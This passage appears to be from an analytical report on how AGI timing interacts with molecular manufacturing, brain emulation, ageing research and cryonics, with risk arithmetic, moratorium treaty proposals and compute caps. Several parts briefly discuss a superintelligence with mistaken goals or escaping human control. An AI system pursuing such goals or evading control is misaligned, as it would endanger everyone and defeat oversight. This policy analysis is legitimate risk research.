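Drexler has spent more than forty years on molecular manufacturing, but he now writes that "AI is pivotal; physical technologies are secondary." He reasons that better robots, larger factories and automated research would increase what people can design and build, even without molecular machines.

Forethought's estimates for ordinary robots support him. A humanoid robot costs about $100,000. If it worked five times as many hours as a person earning $50,000 a year, it would do $250,000 worth of work a year. With $25,000 a year in running costs, it would pay for itself in under six months. If automated factories could each build another in two years, and spent three-quarters of their capacity doing so, their number would double about every two and a half years without atomically precise manufacturing.

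Two and a half years is still much longer than the single day that a crude molecular factory might need. The difference would be important in an arms race, because a country with molecular factories could outbuild a rival with ordinary robots before the rival's industry had doubled once.

Physical technology also becomes more valuable as thinking becomes more abundant. A laboratory with a million AI scientists and one microscope would gain much more from a second microscope than from another million scientists. A machine that made instruments cheaply could then do more for research than a better AI.

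Drexler is probably right that progress in AI will largely determine when the physical technologies arrive, but that doesn't make their effects secondary. For example, if an AGI designed a weapon that only a molecular factory could make, the resulting war would depend on both technologies.

### When AGI might arrive

Forecasts for AGI vary partly because people use the word differently. In September 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said "I do think we're there." AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) points out that neither man defined the term.

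Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, distinguishes minimal AGI, which can do the intellectual tasks that most people typically do, from full AGI, which can also match exceptional achievements such as a new scientific theory. He put the chance of minimal AGI by 2028 at 50 percent and expected full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI, in an interview covered by The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*. His colleague Demis Hassabis, who defines AGI as having the full range of human abilities, expects it in two to three years, as Kanchwala (2026) reports in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*.

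A panel surveyed in the spring of 2026 gave much later dates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* asked when AI would outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median forecast, assuming it happens this century, was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, people with unusually good records of prediction.

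Such panels have recently underestimated how fast AI would progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that most forecasters expected AI to handle three-hour software tasks with 80 percent reliability by the end of 2026, and it did so in April. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics was about 2054. By October 2026, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems in the field.

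But mathematics doesn't require a laboratory, so this record is better evidence about AGI than about anything AGI would have to build. Todd also notes that most forecasters correctly expected little effect on employment or the size of the economy by now.

The table sets published dates beside the waits estimated above.

| Technology | Published date | Possible wait after AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Human emulation | Late 2040s at the earliest (Schons) | 6 to 20 months |
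| Molecular manufacturing | 2110, if possible at all (Snodin) | At least 2 to 14 years |
| Biological immortality | 2030 for escape velocity (Kurzweil), which looks far too early | A year or more to prove rejuvenation, decades to prove that risk stays flat |
| Revival from cryonics | About 2125 by emulation (median neuroscientist) | At least as long as emulation or molecular repair |

If Legg's and Hassabis's dates are right, AGI will arrive well over a decade before the first human emulation and long before a molecular factory. The Forecasting Research Institute's dates, 2047 and 2050, are close to Schons's optimistic date for emulation. But the institute's panel was forecasting AI that meets a very demanding standard, and AI could speed up brain research well before meeting that standard. Schons's date also assumes tens of billions of dollars that no funder has committed, so AGI is likely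 to come first even on the slower forecasts.

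## Which technology should come first

AGI will probably arrive before human brain emulation or a molecular factory, but a different order might be safer. In 2002 Bostrom argued that governments can rarely stop a technology with large commercial potential, but can change how fast it develops and perhaps which technologies come before it. He proposed differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that make other technologies less dangerous. A government worried about biological weapons, for example, could fund vaccines and sensors while delaying work that would help an attacker. The EA Forum's *Differential progress* explains that he meant this as an alternative to slowing all technology.

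It isn't always clear which technologies are beneficial. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, gives the example of a missile shield, which stops missiles, but a country behind one has less to fear from retaliation and might be more willing to strike first. Superintelligence is an even harder case. Bostrom listed it in 2002 among the technologies worth speeding up, and Nielsen suspects few people would do so today.

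### Risks that build up and risks taken once

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom distinguished state risks from step risks. EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* defines a state risk as one that comes from being in a particular situation, so it grows the longer the situation lasts. For example, an asteroid is more likely to hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029. A step risk comes from moving into a new situation, and usually doesn't depend on how long the move takes. The standard example is building the first superintelligence.

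Delay adds to state risks, but it can reduce a step risk if people use the time to prepare. Suppose a superintelligence built today would have a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe and would otherwise remove all other dangers, which together carry a 0.1 percent risk of catastrophe each year. Waiting 20 years would add about 2 percent in risk from those other dangers, so it would be worthwhile if it brought the risk from superintelligence below about 8.2 percent. If the other dangers carried a 1 percent risk each year, no amount of preparation could justify waiting that long.

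Some technologies carry both kinds of risk. The arrival of molecular manufacturing might set off a war, and in every later year somebody could use a factory to make weapons. AI may also carry both. *Superintelligence* is mostly about one decisive event, but *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) argues that smaller disruptions caused by AI could accumulate and weaken democratic institutions and economies. If so, the danger would continue even after the first superintelligence had arrived safely.

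Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, ask what happens if all technology speeds up together. If the yearly risk depends only on the level of technology, faster progress leaves less time at each dangerous level, so the total risk falls or stays the same. If each new technology is a single gamble with fixed odds, faster progress only makes the same gambles happen sooner.

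They warn that this doesn't apply to speeding up some technologies and not others. A version of their example shows why. Let the risk in year t be

1% × A / (1 + t)²

where A is the level of technology, and dividing by (1 + t)² represents safety measures that improve at their own pace. If A grows as the square root of 1 + t, civilisation has about a 98 percent chance of surviving 10,000 years. If A grows as (1 + t) to the power of 1.5, the chance is about 14 percent. An AI race would look like the second case if AI improved much faster than the methods for controlling it.

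### Superintelligence before molecular manufacturing

Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, argued that superintelligence should come before advanced nanotechnology, by which he meant molecular manufacturing. With a premise from his 2002 paper added, the argument goes:

1. If superintelligence is possible, somebody will probably build it eventually, so people will have to face its risks whatever comes first.
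2. A superintelligence could reduce or remove other risks, including war or terrorism with molecular weapons.
3. Molecular manufacturing would do little to reduce the risks of superintelligence.
4. Building molecular factories first therefore means facing both sets of risks, while building superintelligence first might mean facing only one.

He concluded that people should build superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible". If his second premise holds, molecular manufacturing should come first only if

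(1 − m)(1 − s′) > 1 − s

- m is the chance that molecular manufacturing causes a catastrophe before superintelligence arrives.
- s is the chance that superintelligence causes one if it comes first.
- s′ is the chance that superintelligence causes one if it comes second.

In the 2008 Oxford survey, the median estimates of the chance of extinction were 5 percent for molecular weapons and 5 percent for superintelligent AI. At those risks, developing molecular manufacturing first could at best tie with developing superintelligence first, even if the delay made superintelligence perfectly safe. But with risks of 30 percent for superintelligence and 10 percent for molecular manufacturing, molecular manufacturing should come first if the delay would bring the risk from superintelligence below about 22 percent.

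Bostrom's second premise assumes that the superintelligence will be safe, which is a common objection to his argument. He describes several ways this assumption could fail. The makers might build the superintelligence to serve only themselves, or mistakenly give it a goal that leads it to turn the Earth into paperclip factories. It might also create a world that looks good but has lost something essential. But people who built molecular factories first would still have to build a superintelligence later, and could make the same mistakes. The objection therefore changes the best order only if people would be better at building a superintelligence after the delay.

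They might be, since they would have had more years to study the problem. But molecular manufacturing would also provide very cheap computers. According to *Superintelligence 27*, a reading group's summary of part of chapter 14 of Bostrom's book, that is dangerous because developers with more computing power can build an AI by brute force without understanding it well, and small projects that care less about safety can join the race.

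Another weakness of the second premise is that a perfectly obedient superintelligence might obey a government at war. Bostrom expected the first superintelligence to develop molecular manufacturing quickly, along with weapons that could probably disarm a nuclear power. Nielsen points out that if superintelligence helped attackers more than defenders, it would increase the danger from molecular weapons. In a later talk, Nielsen argues that the fundamental danger is the power superintelligence gives people, rather than the chance that it escapes their control.

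Controlling molecular weapons without a superintelligence would also be difficult. In 2002, Bostrom imagined a laboratory building the first general-purpose assembler when designs for destructive replicators were already on the internet. He thought countries would have to limit the assembler's use and monitor each other closely until they had defences. As a last resort, he would accept a pre-emptive attack on a country that refused to take part.

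Bostrom's order still seems better, mainly because cheap computers would make superintelligence harder to control. But that is no longer a reason to hurry. Snodin gave a 1 to 2 percent chance that advanced nanotechnology would arrive by 2040 and before transformative AI. Even if a tenth of those cases ended in catastrophe, the risk would be at most 0.2 percent. Rushing to avoid that risk would be a mistake if it added half a percentage point to the risk from superintelligence.

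By 2014, Bostrom had become less keen on speed. According to *Superintelligence 27*, his book treats faster progress in computer hardware as probably bad, partly because it would bring machine intelligence sooner. He had come to think that waiting was much less dangerous than the transition.

### The case for emulation before AGI

In 2002 Bostrom allowed one possible exception to his preferred order. Molecular manufacturing would make uploading much easier, so it might be worth having first if people wanted to reach superintelligence through emulated humans instead of AI.

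An emulation would start with human values, whereas AGI developers have to give values such as fairness to a machine that has none. Eth (2017), in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, adds that brains tolerate small faults and that psychologists already know how to look for antisocial tendencies. No person has yet taken over the world, and a dangerous emulation would at first be only about as clever as a person.

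Emulations could also do safety research. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, Salamon presents work she did with Carl Shulman. She imagines an arms race in which the leader is four years ahead, the lead she says the United States had with the nuclear bomb. If the leader's emulations ran a thousand times faster than people, they would have 4,000 subjective years to work out how to build AGI safely.

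The speed and cost of running emulations weaken this argument a great deal. On 2026 hardware an emulation would run at one to five times human speed, so a four-year lead would give it at most 20 subjective years. Running 100 emulations for those four years would cost about $140 billion. Salamon's plan needs much faster and cheaper computers, which would also help the leader's rivals build AGI.

Eth hopes that the first people to be uploaded will be unusually ethical, because the public will care who they are. They could teach an AI human values by judging its behaviour far more often than biological people could. But he accepts that this might not happen in an economy like the one Hanson describes, where employers copy whoever is most profitable. Salamon also worries that competition could erode emulations' values, and that a government could keep restarting them from a saved file to stop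 them changing their minds.

### Two transitions instead of one

Salamon expects emulations to design AGI faster than biological researchers could, so the world would go through two dangerous changes, first emulation and then AGI. The formula for molecular manufacturing also applies here, with the risk from emulation in place of m. If emulation carries a 5 percent risk and building AGI directly carries a 20 percent risk, emulation should come first only if it would cut the risk from AGI to below about 16 percent.

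*Superintelligence 27* lists reasons to think that developing emulations first would make the later transition to AGI safer. AGI would have less of an advantage over emulations than over biological people, because emulations would already be fast and numerous. Emulations should also find AGI easier to control, because they would be closer to its level. The first group to develop emulations might have a long enough lead to build AGI without much interference. Bostrom nevertheless thought the overall effect of having two transitions was unclear.

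Eth is more confident, arguing that if a team of very capable emulations couldn't build a safe AGI, biological researchers would be even less likely to. He is probably right about their ability, but building a safe AGI would also take time. Eth concedes that fierce competition between emulations might lead firms to treat safeguards as dispensable. Emulation would make AGI safer only if the leading group used its lead to be careful.

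### Brain research that helps AI developers

Research on emulation might also produce AI loosely based on the brain. Bostrom and Eth both think this is the most dangerous route, worse than either emulation or ordinary AGI, because such an AI would be as hard to understand as a brain but might have no compassion. Salamon points out that faster computers, better brain imaging and better models of neurons would bring both emulation and brain-like AI closer.

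Some opponents conclude that emulation research does more harm than good. They argue that researchers can't emulate a whole person without first understanding much of how the brain works, such as how neurons change during learning. AI developers could use that knowledge years before anyone had a working emulation. These opponents think the project is so difficult that it is much more likely to stall after helping AI than to produce an emulated human mind.

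They also doubt that shortcuts would work. If researchers used machine learning to fill gaps in their data, the emulation might act like a person for 30 seconds and then slowly drift from human behaviour. Leaving out long-term learning would reveal less to AI developers, but an emulation that couldn't form new memories would be a poor safety researcher.

The effect of pursuing emulation first depends heavily on whether the work is finished. Suppose, for illustration, that ordinary AGI carries a 20 percent risk, brain-inspired AI 30 percent, and emulation followed by AGI 15 percent in total. If a research programme is certain to produce either an emulation or brain-inspired AI before ordinary AGI arrives, it reduces the overall risk only if it has more than a two-thirds chance of producing the emulation.

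Eth favours research that helps emulation more than it helps brain-inspired AI, especially tiny probes that could record activity inside a living brain. Somebody copying a brain needs all the details the probes would record, while an AI developer could often replace a missing detail with a different algorithm. The probes might help researchers watch the same synapses change over several days. But recent plans for emulation rely mostly on scanning dead tissue, so Eth's claim that emulation probably needs such probes looks less certain than it did in 2017.

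Even the opponents accept that some research may be safe, especially mapping the brain's wiring without trying to discover how it learns. Shiu's fly model supports this, since his team predicted feeding and grooming from the wiring without first working out the fly's algorithms. But that model can't learn, and a useful emulation would have to, so researchers would eventually need to know how the brain learns, which is the knowledge the opponents want to keep from AI developers.

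Another reply is that emulation might arrive suddenly. A commenter in *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* compares it to stealing a finished technology instead of designing one, since a thief who gradually gets better at picking locks could suddenly gain a huge advance. Emulation itself might arrive this way, but the tools for scanning and modelling brains are improving gradually, and AI developers could use them before emulation works.

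The best reply is that AI developers may not need much help from neuroscience. The opponents admit that AI seems to have taken few ideas from brain research so far, though they think this is because neuroscience is hard. At least one company, Flourish, has reportedly raised $500 million partly to look for the brain's core algorithm. But ordinary AI is now so far ahead of emulation that a partial model of the brain would probably help AI less than it once would have. That lead also makes emulation very unlikely to come first.

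### Longer lives, better preservation and patience

Ageing treatments and better cryonics would not obviously make AGI more dangerous. Ageless rulers could be a problem, but otherwise there is little reason to delay either technology. Both might make AGI safer if people who expected to live longer were less inclined to rush its development.

*Superintelligence 27* explains that someone who cares only about people alive now has a reason to hurry, because most of them will die within a century unless advanced technology saves them. It adds that such a person should become more cautious once people have even a modest chance of living very long lives without AGI.

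Consider an older woman who wants the best chance of living to see AGI turn out well. If she ages normally, she has a 22 percent chance of dying in the next ten years. Suppose AGI has a 20 percent chance of killing everyone if developers build it today, and a 10 percent chance if they wait ten years.

| Her situation | Chance if they build it now | Chance if they wait ten years |
|---|---|---|
| She ages normally | 80% | 70% |
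| She ages normally, but has a 30% chance of revival from cryonics if she dies and AGI goes well | 80% | 76% |
| A treatment holds her yearly risk of death at 0.1% | 80% | 89% |

The treatment gives her a selfish reason to wait. Cryonics would give her one only if her chance of revival were about 50 percent, which is higher than most people could reasonably expect. A healthy 30-year-old would prefer to wait even without the treatment.

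The people who decide how fast to build AGI also have rivals. A chief executive may be willing to wait ten years, but would gain little by waiting if a competitor will finish next year. Data on dictators link longer time horizons to faster economic growth, but investing in one's own country is very different from holding back in a race. Salamon suggests that emulations might take a longer view because they could live indefinitely, though nobody can test this yet.

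A treatment for ageing is also unlikely to arrive before AGI. Preservation is already available, but only about 740 people are in storage, so it has had little chance to change anyone's attitude to risk. Improving it is worthwhile for the patients' sake, and any effect on AGI would be a small bonus.

### What people can still change

Human emulation would probably have to arrive more than a decade before Schons's optimistic date to come before AGI, and fewer than 500 people were working in the field in 2025. Extra money alone is unlikely to speed it up that much, so anyone who wants emulation first would also have to slow down AI.

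Nielsen thinks Bostrom was too quick to dismiss bans. He compares a ban to a lock, which is worth having even though it won't stop a determined burglar. One possible barrier is to restrict the supply of advanced chips. ASML has a near-monopoly on the most advanced machines for printing them, and in 2018 the United States pressed the company to restrict sales to China. People in the industry have told Nielsen that ASML's lead is very hard to copy, and he thinks catching up could take well over a decade. Such restrictions can hold back one country without slowing the companies that still get the chips.

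Eth would rather speed up safeguards, such as research on AI safety, than slow down AI. Far fewer people work on safeguards than on AI, so each additional person makes more difference. People with money at stake would resist calls to slow down, and if only the careful developers listened, the careless ones would take the lead.

Starting early is no longer an option. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, a map of the book's arguments, presents a case for starting a large research effort as soon as possible. The argument is that people won't prepare seriously until they see such an effort, and that starting with primitive tools gives them more time to prepare because success takes longer. That may have been good advice in 2014, but the large effort is now well under way and its tools are no longer primitive.

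Emulation could still come before superintelligence, even if it comes after AGI. Salamon mentions that developers might use a limited AGI to develop emulations, which would then help build more advanced AI. If emulation took 7 to 20 months after AGI, developers would have to keep AI close to human level for at least that long. In 2003 Bostrom thought superintelligence might follow human-level AI within days, in which case emulations would arrive too late unless developers paused AI development to wait for them.

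People have the most influence over molecular manufacturing, because nobody is close to building a factory. Bostrom wanted defences in place before many countries could make molecular weapons. Governments with access to AGI could have it design sensors and protective equipment first, and put off work on general-purpose factories. They would have to agree on which designs were defensive, and missile shields would still be hard to classify.

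## If AGI is delayed or stopped

In the case considered here, governments or companies stop anyone from training general AI above some level of ability, while ordinary science and specialised AI, such as programs that design proteins, continue. A world war could also stop AGI, but it would probably stop the other four technologies too.

On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, proposed that AI companies agree on how far superintelligence may exceed people, with limits that could rise as safety methods improved (OpenAI, *People must remain in control of the future*). Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it. Their proposal is also looser than the cap considered here, because it would allow AGI.

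A stricter plan comes from Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Their draft treaty, which the United States and China would lead, would:

- ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations, and require approval above 10²²
- ban clusters of more than 16 H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside monitored buildings
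- ban research into better methods for general AI
- allow exceptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving cars.

Sixteen H100s would need about two years at full speed to perform 10²⁴ operations. But Scher and colleagues report that better methods cut the operations needed for a given level of ability to a third each year. After ten years at that rate, the same chips could reach the same level of ability in 18 minutes, so the treaty restricts research as well as chips. They think the halt might have to last for decades, and accept that governments are not yet willing to agree to it.

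### Whether a cap would cover emulations

The draft treaty defines AI as including any computational system that performs tasks requiring cognition, planning or learning, which would cover a whole-brain emulation doing human work. The treaty also counts adjusting an AI's parameters through learning as training. An emulation learns by changing its synapses, so running one could count as training. If all its operations counted, an emulation running at 10¹⁹ operations a second would pass the legal limit in about 28 hours.

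Other proposals would treat emulations differently. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight of them, four of which set limits on computing. Two would restrict processing speed, one to 10¹⁹ operations a second and the other to 10²⁰. An emulation at human speed would be at the lower limit, and a more efficient program would be well below it. OpenAI prefers to measure perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, but this would miss emulations because language models already predict text better than people do.

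A cap meant to prevent superintelligence would eventually have to cover emulations, though at first they would be too expensive to matter much. One forecast puts the world's AI chips at the equivalent of 40 million H100s by the end of 2026, which could run only about 2,000 emulations even if they did nothing else. But if chips became a thousand times cheaper, a company could run 10,000 copies of one AI researcher. Scher and colleagues expect inspectors to enforce the research ban partly because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

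Banning emulations outright would be hard to justify if they are conscious, since enforcing the ban could mean killing people. Governments could instead license each copy, which would be practical while an emulation still needed a building full of chips.

### What the four technologies could still do

A cap would increase the importance of whole-brain emulation the most. If the cap lasted 25 years, emulation could arrive before AGI on Schons's optimistic timetable, and cheap copies of researchers could then speed up growth much as AGI would. The treaty might delay emulation, though, because governments could extend its research ban to studies of how the brain learns.

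Molecular manufacturing would probably take longer. If Snodin's median date of 2110 is right, the cap would have to last most of a century for a molecular factory to arrive before AGI. Molecular factories could also make the cap unenforceable by letting anyone print a powerful computer at home, since inspectors can track AI chips only while a few companies make them.

Ageing research would lose less than the other fields, because specialised AI could still design drugs and clinical trials would be slow anyway. Cryonics organisations could keep preserving patients, who would wait longer for revival. If storage has a 1 percent chance of failing each year, an extra 30 years would cut a patient's chance of remaining preserved by about a quarter.

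### The cost of a ten-year delay

Around 170,000 people die every day, according to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026). At that rate, about 62 million people die each year and 620 million in ten years, equal to about 7.6 percent of the 8.2 billion people now alive.

If AGI would end all death on the day it arrived, delaying it by ten years would result in as many expected deaths as a 7.6 percent risk of killing everyone. Judged by deaths alone, the delay would be worth it only if it lowered the risk of AGI killing everyone by more than 7.6 percentage points, for example from 20 percent to below 12.4 percent.

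AGI would not save everyone, however, because some treatments would fail and some patients couldn't get them. If a cap on AI still allowed specialised systems, researchers would also find some of the same treatments during the delay.

| Share of the 620 million that earlier AGI would save | Equivalent risk of killing everyone |
|---|---|
| 100% | 7.6% |
| 50% | 3.8% |
| 25% | 1.9% |
| 10% | 0.8% |

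Slow clinical trials reduce the figure less than one might expect. If each treatment took ten years to test after AGI arrived, delaying AGI by ten years would still delay every treatment by ten years.

The figure also falls if AGI only lengthens life a little. Suppose it would give each person ten extra years. Someone who died during the delay would lose those extra years, while the average person killed in a catastrophe would lose them and about 40 years of ordinary life. Counted in years of life, the ten-year delay would be as bad as a 1.5 percent risk of killing everyone, even if AGI could have helped all 620 million people who died during it.

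### The answer for people now alive

Bostrom asks what would be best for existing people, leaving future generations aside. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would hold everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, so that they lived another 1,400 years on average. If the only choice is between building it now and never building it, building it raises life expectancy as long as the risk of killing everyone is below 97 percent:

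(1 − risk) × 1,400 > 40

If a superintelligence would add only 20 years, the limit falls to 33 percent.

A choice between now and never makes the case for speed look stronger than it is, because people could also wait until the technology was safer. For that choice, Bostrom's simplest model gives the best delay as

t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

- t is the delay in years. If the formula gives a negative number, people should launch immediately.
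- p is the risk of killing everyone if they launch today.
- r is how quickly safety research reduces that risk. A fall of 10 percent a year makes r about 0.105.
- m₀ is the yearly death rate before superintelligence, 1/40.
- m₁ is the yearly death rate afterwards, 1/1,400.

The table applies the formula to several cases.

| Risk today | Risk falls by 1% a year | By 10% a year | By 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
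| 5% | No delay | No delay | 7 months |
| 20% | No delay | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | No delay | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |

A long delay gains little if research barely reduces the risk, because people die while waiting, and it is unnecessary if research reduces the risk very quickly. Someone who faces a 50 percent risk that falls by 10 percent a year should wait 9.4 years and then accept the remaining risk of about 19 percent.

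Bostrom also considers people who care less about the distant future, or who value their thousandth year of life less than their fortieth. These preferences usually lengthen the delay, but seldom to several decades.

Bostrom's more detailed models favour moving quickly until AGI is possible and then pausing for months or a few years before using it widely. Researchers would learn more during this pause than during an earlier one because they could test the actual system. A cap that stops anyone from building AGI would prevent such tests. Scher and colleagues reply that nobody can reliably predict when a system will become dangerous, and that once a dangerous system exists, governments would have to control everyone who could run it. Bostrom's late pause therefore works only if developers recognise the danger in time and are still in a position to stop.

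In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom reads Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as an argument for accelerating AI, a position Haggstrom calls abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom doesn't quite argue for that. In a note introducing the forum version, he wrote that anyone deciding which timeline was best overall would have to consider important factors he had left out.

### The answer for future generations

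The biggest of those factors is the number of people who might live later. Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003) argues that advanced technology could support an enormous number of happy lives across the reachable universe, so each year of delay loses a huge number of them, but extinction would lose them all. He concluded that people who count future lives equally should try to make technological development as safe as possible rather than as fast as possible.

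Suppose a good future would last a billion years. A ten-year delay would lose one part in 100 million of it, so the delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk of extinction by more than 0.000001 percentage points. For people who care about future generations, the 620 million deaths during the delay still matter, but much less than even a slight change in that risk.

This doesn't justify waiting forever, because other dangers build up in the meantime. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, was surprised by how easily it could be rational for humanity to accept a risk of a few percent from AI. For example, if other dangers carry a 0.1 percent risk each year and research reduces the AI risk by only 2 percent of its current level each year, waiting stops being worthwhile once the AI risk falls to about 5 percent.

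A pause might also become permanent. Bostrom warns that people could keep extending a short moratorium, or that the apparatus for enforcing it could lead to a totalitarian government. If a ten-year pause had a 1 percent chance of ruining the long-term future in one of these ways, it would have to lower the risk from AGI by more than one percentage point to be worthwhile. A permanent pause would do less harm if emulation could eventually provide most of what AGI would have provided.

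### Preservation as a way to wait

The two answers would be closer if people who died during a delay could later be revived. The neuroscientist Ariel Zeleznikow-Johnston argues in an essay that people would feel less pressure to rush AI if the dying had a plausible way to reach future medicine. The Cryonics Society, which supports the practice, calls the essay speculative and reports that doctors in a survey he cites gave a median 25 percent chance that a preserved patient could eventually be revived.

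If AGI would otherwise end all death at once, preservation would reduce the cost of a ten-year delay as follows.

| Share of dying people preserved | Chance of revival | Equivalent risk of killing everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 25% | 7.5% |
| 50% | 25% | 6.6% |
| 90% | 80% | 2.1% |

Preservation would therefore have to be common and reliable to make much difference. Preserving half of those who die would mean treating 85,000 people a day. At $45,000 each, the current price for preserving a brain at Sparks, this would cost about $1.4 trillion a year. A surgical team would also have to reach most patients within minutes of death.

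Cryonics patients would then have to stay preserved until somebody could revive them. If revival meant emulation, the world's present chips could run only about 2,000 of them at a time. A cap that restricted chip production would prolong the shortage.

Reliable preservation would weaken a public argument for building AGI quickly, that every year of delay causes 62 million deaths. It might do little to change the minds of AI executives, who have rivals to worry about.

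A treatment for ageing would serve the same purpose better, since patients would keep living with their families and most people would want it. In Bostrom's example, people become confident that ageing will slow by 90 percent within five years. Waiting 50 years for AGI would then carry about the same risk of dying as waiting less than ten years does now. People could become more patient as soon as they expected the treatment, before it was available.

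### Emulation before a moratorium collapses

Some supporters of emulation hope that a moratorium would give trusted people time to be copied and to work on AI safety. A calculation from 2026 asks how much early funding would improve the chance of having emulations before the moratorium collapsed. It uses the formula

V ≈ hΔe^(−hT)

- V is the increase in that chance.
- h is the moratorium's risk of collapsing each month.
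- T is the number of months needed to build an emulation.
- Δ (delta) is the number of months that early funding saves.

Speeding up emulation makes little difference if the moratorium is very stable, because emulations will arrive before it ends anyway, or if it is about to collapse, because they will still arrive too late. V is highest when h = 1/T, where it equals Δ/(2.718 × T).

The calculation assumes that emulation takes 12 months and that spending $100 million before AGI saves 0.3 months. V, the chance that this spending makes emulations arrive in time, is then at most 0.9 percent, or about 0.3 percent if the moratorium's risk of collapse is less favorable. The calculation also assumes a 1 percent chance that the world agrees on a moratorium and that emulations would be useful during it. If having them in time would lower the risk of catastrophe by ten percentage points, the $100 million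 reduces the overall risk by about 3 in a million, using the lower value of V.

The 0.3-month figure is the weakest assumption. It is a guess that depends on near-AGI systems being available to do most of the research during the moratorium, which would make nearly all earlier work obsolete. Under a cap imposed well before AGI, human researchers would need that earlier work. If emulation took 25 years and early funding saved five of them, the same formula would give a gain of up to about 7 percent. But saving five years would probably cost billions of dollars, and the moratorium would have to last for decades.
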